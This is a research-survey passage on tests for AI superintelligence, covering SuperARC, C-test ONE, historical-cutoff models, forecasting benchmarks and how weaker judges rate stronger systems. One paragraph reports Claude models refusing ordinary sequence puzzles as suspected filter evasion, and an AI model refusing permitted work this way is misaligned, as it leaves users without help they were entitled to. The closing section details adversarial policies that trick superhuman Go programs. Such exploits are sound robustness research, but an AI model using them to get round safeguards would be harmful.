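*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026), is a more recent attempt to build a test for superintelligence on the same theory. It argues that compressing data and predicting what comes next are mathematically equivalent, and that understanding something requires compressing it. Newton's laws, for instance, gave a compact account of how the planets move but needed a special correction for Mercury. General relativity covers all the planets, including Mercury, with a single set of equations.

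In the test, AI models must predict the next digits of a sequence, or write a formula or program that reproduces it. The sequences range from obvious patterns to apparent randomness.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rank the sequences using estimates of *K*. For short strings, the estimates come from running a huge number of tiny programs and counting how often each string comes out. A string that comes out often is likely to have a short program, and its estimated *K* is roughly the negative logarithm of its frequency. A string that made up one output in 1,024 would get an estimate of 10 bits.

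This is too slow for long strings, so Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cut those into blocks. They add up the estimates for the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of how often each block occurs. Sixteen copies of a block estimated at 25 bits would come to 25 + 4 = 29 bits. The result depends on the block size, and the method can miss patterns that run across several blocks. They acknowledge these limits but think they matter little here, because the models failed mainly on short sequences.

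The main ranking uses 100 short binary sequences. A model has to give a formula for each, and the score is

*φ* = *δ*<sub>1</sub>*ρ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*<sub>2</sub>*ρ*<sub>2</sub>/10 + *δ*<sub>3</sub>*ρ*<sub>3</sub>/100

where *ρ*<sub>1</sub> is the share of answers that reproduce the sequence from a real rule, *ρ*<sub>2</sub> the share that only list the positions of the 1s, and *ρ*<sub>3</sub> the share that copy the sequence out. Each *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the answers compress the data. A model that only ever copied could score at most 0.01.

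The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042. It reproduced every sequence, but only by listing the positions of the 1s. Versions of Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek copied out every sequence and scored about 0.008. In a separate task, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages, and most of the correct ones simply printed the sequence. Later models did worse on the main ranking, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got all 100 sequences wrong and scored zero.

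Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from AGI and ASI, and that further progress will require combining them with symbolic methods, which search explicitly for rules and programs. King's College London's announcement, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who took the results as support for that view. It also mentions that the senior author, Hector Zenil, founded a company that applies "Superintelligence" to healthcare.

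The zeros are hard to interpret. Any of the newer models could have scored above zero by copying the sequence, as older ones did. They may instead have tried to find real rules and failed, which would not show that they had become less able. The scoring formula also gives almost no credit for copying a truly random sequence, even though copying is the right answer in that case because no program is much shorter than the sequence itself.

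The method that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use to estimate complexity got the perfect score of 1.000, which they say follows from the design. They treat the method as an example of what an ASI would do. But it consists of a table of tiny programs and a rule for joining them, and it can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a perfect score can't be enough to show superintelligence. They accept a version of this point, writing that a system could excel at SuperARC with no common sense or social intelligence.

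Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, also criticises SuperARC for using a fixed list of mostly binary sequences without checking whether each has only one defensible continuation, and for treating shared human knowledge as contamination. Language models scored much higher when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas, so they based the ranking on binary strings alone. Hernández-Orallo is not surprised that models mostly copy when the test is so narrow.

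### How C-test ONE works

Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, released in October 2026, replaces the simple computer of the original C-test with a language model. A "program" is now an English description, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and the model runs it by reading it and continuing the sequence.

The length of a description *p* is its cost in bits, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to those words after seeing the start of the sequence. Predictable words are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. The running time *τ* is the number of tokens the model writes before it finishes. The difficulty of an item is then

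*Kt* = min<sub>*p*</sub> {cost(*p* | start) + log<sub>2</sub> *τ*(*p* | start)}

over all the descriptions that lead the model to the right continuation. After 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 the model needs no description at all, so the cost is zero and only the running time counts.

Items go through five stages. In the first, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, writes a rule on a given theme. The instructions specify how many facts the rule should use and how many operations it should perform on them. For example, one rule takes items in turn from the Michelin star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week, so its sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday".

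To validate each item, Gemini then follows the rule several times in new sessions, without seeing the original sequence. An item passes only if the results agree, and 107 of 151 items passed.

Gemini then looks for rival rules that fit the start of the sequence but continue it differently. The reference model, a small open model called Qwen3-14B with 14 billion parameters, determines how many bits each rule needs. A rival counts against the item unless it needs at least 20.6 bits more than the shortest correct rule, which is the number of bits added by an exception such as "except the seventh term". If a rival falls within that margin, the tester shows more of the sequence, which usually makes the rivals longer because they have more to account for. The Michelin sequence was questionable after five terms but not after 13. This stage left 71 items.

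In the fourth stage, Qwen3-14B has to continue the sequence correctly with the help of some description. It failed on the Michelin sequence without help, because the first 13 terms include only four tastes and the model went back to "sweet" after the fourth. The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, made no difference. The hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, worked after 1,184 tokens, which add 10.2 bits and bring the item's difficulty to 41.8 bits. Qwen3-14B certified 51 items in this way.

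Finally, twelve other models take the test. They get only the start of each sequence and three attempts to give the next five terms, all of which must be right. On the Michelin item, 14 of the 36 attempts succeeded. When models failed, they had often left out umami, the fifth taste.

### Why a weak examiner can set hard questions

Another item shows how a small model can set a question that much stronger models can't answer. It begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are snooker balls in order of value, and the numbers come from a recipe:

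- Multiply the term's position by the value of the ball and square the result.
- Add up the digits, add the position and reverse the digits of the total.
- Halve the number if it is even.

For the fourth term, brown is worth 4, and 4 × 4 = 16. The square of 16 is 256, whose digits add up to 13. Adding 4 gives 17, which becomes 71 when reversed.

Anyone who has the recipe can follow it, and Qwen3-14B did so in about 6,000 tokens. Somebody who sees only the sequence has to infer the recipe from it, and even 60 terms show little of the arithmetic. All 36 attempts by the twelve models failed, although nearly all of them got the colours right. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave the same wrong continuation at least once.

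The examiner never has to solve the item, because the rule comes first and the sequence is generated from it. Factoring a large number is likewise much harder than checking the answer. The method also estimates an item's difficulty before anyone has solved it, which a list of open problems can't do. The snooker item has a difficulty of 303 bits. Taken literally, this means that a search through descriptions in order of their probability under Qwen3-14B could take 2<sup>303</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>91</sup>. A stronger model could direct the search better and need far fewer.

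### The results

Success fell steadily as the calculated difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that harder items always had lower success rates. With only 51 items, the true figure could plausibly be from −0.87 to −0.67. The correlation is a good result for a measure that uses no data about how the twelve models perform.

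The theory behind the measure may not explain all of the correlation, because simply counting the characters in each original rule gives −0.68. The running time, which distinguishes *Kt* from *K*, adds almost nothing, since the correlation without it is −0.78. Hernández-Orallo keeps it partly because it may matter more when models reason for billions of tokens, though even a million tokens would add only 20 bits.

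The test also measures each model's ability in bits, defined as the difficulty at which the model has a 50% chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, has an ability of about 160 bits. The ranking by ability agrees fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a correlation of 0.76 over the ten models that appear in both.

Hernández-Orallo uses the term "supra-intelligence window" for the range of difficulty where a model should mostly fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated chance of success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits, so the test seems to have about 190 bits of room for stronger models.

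### Ten items at the top

That range contains only ten items. The hardest is at 380 bits, and the next two are both at 303, so a system with a true ability of 320 bits would be hard to distinguish from one at 370.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With only ten items, its true success rate on such items could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the data don't even establish that it should fail two thirds of the time. Hernández-Orallo says this makes the position and length of the window uncertain, and that a battery twice the size would probably narrow the range a good deal.

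At least two of the ten items seem to be misplaced. One uses the days of the week and the three little pigs' building materials, and the other uses chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. Qwen3-14B could continue these sequences only when the description spelled out the lists, which made the description long. The six strongest models succeeded on 78% of their attempts at the first item and 61% at the second. On the other eight items, no more than 19% of all attempts succeeded.

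Every difficulty figure is an upper limit, because an untried description may give a lower one. A longer search can only lower the figures, and it did for both of these items.

The test also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to 16,000 tokens per answer, while OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion to solve the forced Navier–Stokes problem. A model that fails under a short limit wouldn't necessarily fail under a longer one. Safety filters often made the Claude models refuse to answer, perhaps because the sequences looked like attempts to get round the filters. Hernández-Orallo reran the Claude models, using other models to answer after a refusal, and roughly two fifths of the answers recorded for Claude Fable 5.1 came from a substitute. None of the twelve models belonged to the GPT-6 series, so part of the window may already have closed.

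### How much depends on the reference machine

An item's difficulty in bits depends on the model used to measure it. One item is made by reversing the names of the months, keeping three letters of each and adding a number, which gives "yra1, yra2, hcr3". Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed". Two other models needed the whole rule, and the difficulty is 114 bits for the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning, which is similar in size to Qwen3-14B but comes from another developer.

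The ranking of the twelve models hardly changes between reference machines, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Their abilities in bits also stay roughly in proportion, and are about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, much like distances converted from miles to kilometres.

If that holds up, it partly answers Brock's complaint that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Bits have a true zero and can be added, unlike IQ points. But the bits here measure the length of a search, and an extra 80 bits makes the search 2<sup>80</sup> times longer, so a model with an ability of 160 bits isn't "twice as intelligent" as one with 80 in any everyday sense.

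The supra-intelligence window is much more fragile than the ranking. On Phi-4-reasoning's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's window begins at 178 bits, and Phi-4-reasoning certified nothing above 187, which leaves only 9 bits. On Qwen3-8B's scale, the window would begin at 283 bits, but the hardest item is at 190, so there is no window. Only Qwen3-14B certified all ten items at the top. The claim that a small model can set questions well beyond the best models therefore depends on results from one small model, though the snooker item shows that it is possible.

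Stronger reference machines should extend the scale, but they could also cause practically unsolvable items to be rated as easy. Some rules are short and easy to follow but practically impossible to work out from their results. A cryptographic hash, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. A sequence of hashes would have a low *Kt*, but nobody could solve it. C-test ONE contains no such items because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash unaided, but a stronger reference model might be able to.

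### From sequences to superintelligence

An ASI might find a better rule than the one the examiner intended. The test compares each rule only with the alternatives that Gemini generated, and a later check found simpler interpretations for three of the 51 items. In one, the models continued the first terms as the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb". Removing the three items strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

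Errors of this kind are easier to confirm than errors in an ordinary answer key. If a system gives an unexpected answer, the tester can ask for the rule behind it, run that rule and calculate its complexity. If the rule fits the start of the sequence and is less complex than the official one, the item was faulty, even if no person would have thought of that rule.

It is harder to establish whether a high score indicates other abilities. The argument that it does is that much of science consists of inferring a hidden cause from its effects, as a geologist does from seismic readings. Levin's search applies to any problem of this form, and Hernández-Orallo chose sequences as a convenient first example. The agreement with Epoch's index shows that current models that are good at sequences tend to be good at other things.

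That agreement could easily break down. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a collection of special-purpose programs, including one for number series, might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. C-test ONE can produce new items on demand, which protects it against leaked answers but not against practice. Its code is public, so a developer could generate any number of training items and build a system that was superhuman at sequences but mediocre at other tasks, much as a chess engine is superhuman only at chess.

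The hardest items also test an odd skill. The snooker rule is difficult because it strings together arbitrary steps, and a system that could work it out would be more like a brilliant codebreaker than a brilliant physicist. Physicists look for short rules that explain many observations, and they can usually choose their next experiment, while someone taking the C-test can't choose anything. Legg and Hutter criticized the original version for this, writing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step, with difficulty based on how complex a winning strategy is instead of how complex the game is to describe.

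Repeated failure would be more informative than success. Given enough time, a system that exceeded people at virtually all tasks should find most patterns that a 14-billion-parameter model can follow, except for anything like a cipher. If it kept failing on items of moderate difficulty, that would be good evidence that it wasn't an ASI.

The scale has no threshold for ASI. It also has no mark for human ability, because Hernández-Orallo tested no people. A future system with an ability of 400 bits would extend sequences far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody could yet say how far ahead of a person either system was.

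## Tests that hide the answer in the past or the future

Tests based on dates use real discoveries and events instead of artificial puzzles. A tester can train a system only on text written before people made a discovery and see whether the system makes it too, or ask the system about a future event, which people can also try to predict, and wait. In both cases, the tester checks the answer against what actually happened. For past discoveries, though, the tester has to keep all later text out of the training data.

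### The Einstein test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed asking an AI system to repeat one of the great breakthroughs of science. They want breakthroughs that took creative thought, so they leave out penicillin, which owed much to luck. They prefer physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether two differently worded theories are equivalent. The test has six steps:

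1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a committee, which checks that neither favours a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the breakthrough, for example special relativity (1905).
3. The committee assembles all the data available before the breakthrough, possibly with simulated sensory experience.
4. The system trains on this data, and the committee verifies that nobody steers it towards the solution.
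5. The committee sets problems that puzzled scientists at the time, worded so that they don't suggest the form of the answer, or even that there is one.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system requests, if scientists of the period could have done it at a reasonable cost.

The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. To pass, it needs a theory that is equivalent to the historical one or includes it.

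Setting the problems is difficult. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest, as one example, asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of special relativity that experimenters first confirmed in 1938, so mentioning it would reveal part of the answer.

They call this a test of candidacy for superintelligence. A system that passed would have matched some of the greatest human insights, so it might be able to surpass them. Failure wouldn't rule out superintelligence, because earlier periods left much less data and a system might need as much data as exists today to do well.

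In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of AGI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

Nearly the same test can be labelled a test of AGI or of ASI because the labels assume different human standards. Hassabis expects an AGI to have the full range of human abilities, including Einstein's. Benrimoh and colleagues treat matching Einstein as a sign that a system could go further. If AGI means the ability of a typical person, the test is far too hard, since almost nobody would pass it. It is too easy for the stricter definitions of ASI, because matching one physicist on one problem is much less than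 outperforming thousands of experts on nearly everything.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. 张 reports that Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested, to explain the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the physics writing of its period.

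The partial success is weak evidence. Old books already contained a similar idea, since Newton had proposed that light consists of particles. Einstein's 1905 paper also made the energy of each quantum proportional to the light's frequency, which a remark about pulses doesn't do. The failures are a little more informative, because the lift was a large hint that the Einstein test would not allow.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues knew of no larger historical model, so Hla's was presumably smaller.

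Researchers measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to Talkie, a language model trained on old text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. The researchers also had models trained on the old text write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, one model turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers mention the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as discoveries that future models might try to anticipate.

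Talkie also shows how hard it is to enforce a cutoff. Archives contain wrong dates, and new editions of old books have modern introductions. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The final version contains some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern AI software transcribes old scans more accurately than older programs, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

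This kind of leakage casts much more doubt on a pass than on a failure. If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, a single encyclopaedia entry that slipped through might explain it. A failure despite some leakage would be more convincing. Telling a modern model to ignore knowledge from after 1911 doesn't solve the problem either. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

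The failures so far are very weak evidence of what a large model could do. Qwen3-14B, the small reference model for C-test ONE, is about the same size as Talkie, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as Talkie's. Old text is also harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the scans raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model roughly as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A historical model with the abilities of a 2026 system would need some substitute for the missing text, such as practice on mathematics problems that contain no later physics.

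Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Twins like this could help testers interpret a failure. If the modern twin can't do original physics either, the historical model may have failed simply because it is small.

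### Whether language models can make the leap

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that a bigger language model would be enough. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from known rules, induction is finding a rule that fits many observations, and abduction is inventing a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that general relativity also required abduction.

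Einstein had very little evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. The theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the axioms of a new theory, because it has to start from axioms. Einstein found the crucial one in 1907, when he imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks this took a physical imagination that language models lack, and proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results.

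Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. Einstein made his leap in 1907 and published it in a review article that year, so Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would allow it into the training data, and a model might pass the test by deduction alone. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test Zahavy's argument much better.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a broader hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", which they attribute to Lerchner. AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be able to recombine those concepts but not form new ones from raw observations. If so, rapid progress on benchmarks may only mean that systems are mastering what people already understand. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could reach general relativity if it were trained on as much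 text as today's models but with only the science known before Newton.

This thought experiment removes the shortage of text, but it sets a harsh standard, since physicists needed more than two centuries and many intermediate ideas to get from Newton to general relativity. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They think large groups of AI systems might still amount to an ASI even if the barrier kept each system near human level.

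Zahavy's critics mostly dispute the need for physical imagination. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the radiation from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in units of

*E* = *hν*

where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. Planck didn't have to imagine any physical sensation to do this. Balani and Panda also summarise a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. However, that route starts from quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1915.

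Balani and Panda nevertheless agree that language models can't make such leaps. They think a system abandons a basic rule only when being wrong has physical consequences for it, and a language model faces none. Their account of Planck is doubtful, though. They write that he had no data to compress and was responding to classical theory's absurd prediction of infinite energy. Historians generally give more weight to measurements from the autumn of 1900, which contradicted the formula Planck had been defending. If the historians are right, Planck had the kind of error signal that Einstein lacked, and quantum theory would make an easier Einstein test than general relativity.

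An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gives Zahavy some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. It had plenty of data, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. But this was a specialised model of orbits, and the result may not apply well to a large language model trained on thousands of physics books.

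The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against the broad form of the abstraction barrier. In May, for example, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it drew on ideas already in the literature.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence against Zahavy, whose proposal about simulated worlds applies only to the physical sciences. An open conjecture gives an AI system a definite goal, and a proof checker can confirm success. Einstein had to decide that a theory with almost no known errors needed replacing, and none of these results tests that kind of judgment.

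### Backtests on recent science

Researchers can run smaller versions of the Einstein test on recent discoveries. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether a system could choose questions worth asking. The system used papers from before 2021 about the atmospheres of planets around other stars to produce ten research questions, and an AI judge compared these with 1,891 later papers. The judge found that astronomers had answered two of the questions, partly addressed seven and raised one without resolving it. One answered question was whether a surprisingly low measurement of water on one planet was real, and later analyses indicated that it wasn't.

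Ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because astronomers study these planets constantly and might have pursued almost any sensible question about them. The questions also show signs of hindsight. A language model worded them, and a human editor rewrote three of them. One is whether the James Webb Space Telescope has confirmed predictions made before its launch, which took place a year after the cutoff.

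In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and DNA changes with specified effects on gene activity. They used a stricter standard, counting a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

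Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on many one-off facts gives more probability to statements it has never seen, and these include both discoveries and falsehoods. Suppose a fraction *γ* of a model's plausible new statements is true. It should then make

*γ* / (1 − *γ*)

discoveries for every falsehood. If half the statements are true, the ratio is one to one, and if a tenth are true, it is one to nine. A tester who counts only the discoveries will therefore overrate a system that guesses a lot.

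Backtests also have a ceiling, because they give a system credit only for findings that people have since confirmed. A system far ahead of science would lose marks for true discoveries that nobody else had made yet. The tester could check those discoveries in a laboratory, but this would be much slower.

Moving the cutoff further back could extend the scale. If a system discovered general relativity using only the knowledge of 1880, it would be 35 years ahead of Einstein. But each cutoff would need a newly trained model, and earlier cutoffs leave even less text to train it on.

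### Predicting events

When a test asks about future events, the answers can't be in the training data. Most such tests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *N* is the number of questions, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

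The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Half its questions are about data such as share prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, which combine many people's bets or forecasts into a probability for each event. ForecastBench treats this probability as a market price.

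The superforecasters' lead shrank quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). ForecastBench later adopted an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On that index, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 in April 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

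By July the gap was too small to detect. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant overall difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41). This is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference that the data are too few to reveal. On the market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters.

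Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is reasonable. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, but the human forecasts used here date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. The institute acknowledges that this baseline is becoming less reliable and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has therefore not been disproved, especially since it covers teams with simple tools.

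Some AI systems may also be relying on other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that repeating this price would score 70.9 on the market questions. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

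### How much chance leaves to predict

A very able forecaster may beat good human ones by only a little, because chance limits everyone. Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, given everything that a forecaster could find out. The expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is

(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second. If *q* is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. It would take about 340 such questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

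*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can beat a well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. The superforecasters in Dominus beat the market by 0.017, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, though on different questions. If those figures are right, there may be little room to improve on either of them on questions of this kind.

Football shows how unpredictable outcomes can hide differences in ability. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Even an ASI might not have done much better if matches depend on lucky deflections and refereeing decisions that nobody could foresee.

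However, nobody knows the true value of *q* for a football match or an election, and it depends on the information available. An eclipse seems random to someone who knows no astronomy. An ASI might find clues that every human forecaster misses, so the limit on its score could be much lower than present results suggest. A score close to zero on hundreds of questions that experts considered nearly even would be very strong evidence of superhuman forecasting. If a system only matched the experts, it might have no more ability than they do, or there might be nothing more to predict.

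## What games and weaker judges show about assessing stronger systems

Chess programs have been stronger than every person for about two decades, so people already have experience rating players far better than themselves. Researchers have also run experiments in which a weak judge assesses a stronger system on questions with known answers. Both give some idea of how well a weaker assessor can judge a stronger system.

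### Rating players that no person can beat

Chess players use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

With a 400-point lead, A should score 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 1,200 points gives 99.9%, and a lead of 1,600 gives 99.99%.

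Human opponents therefore soon stop being useful for telling strong programs apart. Suppose one program is rated 1,200 points above the best human player and another is rated 1,600 above. Ignoring draws, the weaker program should lose about one game in a 1,000-game match against that person. It has a 37% chance of winning every game, and that result would not distinguish it from the stronger program. If the two programs play each other instead, the stronger should score 91%, and 20 games will usually show which is better.

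Testers therefore rate programs by having them play each other. As with benchmark stitching, only differences between ratings are meaningful. Ratings also stop rising as players approach perfect play. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win, even against an ASI, by saying 1 and then making the total 6, 11, 16 and 21. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. More capable models wrote better programs until they found this strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

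### Exact truth in chess endings

Ratings show who wins, but not which moves were mistakes. In chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, testers can identify mistakes using an endgame tablebase, which gives the result of perfect play for every such position.

A computer builds the tablebase backwards, using only the rules of chess. It starts with every checkmate, then finds the positions from which a player can reach one in a single move and marks them as wins. If every legal move from a position leads to a win for the opponent, it marks that position as a loss. It repeats these steps until no more positions change, and the remaining positions are draws.

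Tablebases have corrected human experts. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a tablebase to show that a king and two bishops usually beat a king and knight. Chess writers had long believed that the side with the knight could hold out by setting up a particular defence. In one seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and no person could have worked them out.

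A tester who can't play chess can find errors in a superhuman program's endgame play by checking its moves against tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. In the same way, a proof checker can find errors in a proof it could never have written. But the chess method depends on listing every possible position. The seven-piece tables already cover more than 400 trillion positions, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

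### A superhuman player that loses to a trick

Go has far too many positions for a tablebase of the full board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead looked for errors by training a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly, and could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. The first version learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without looking ahead, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a second version learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected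 the danger only one move before losing the ring.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that lose to the same trick.

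No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, and so above every human champion, but amateurs beat the adversary.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with more training it recovered to 47% at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair:

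- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another, trained against an earlier version, found an unrelated trick in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used on the final KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
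- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program of professional strength on a design originally meant for language. It also lost to ring attacks.

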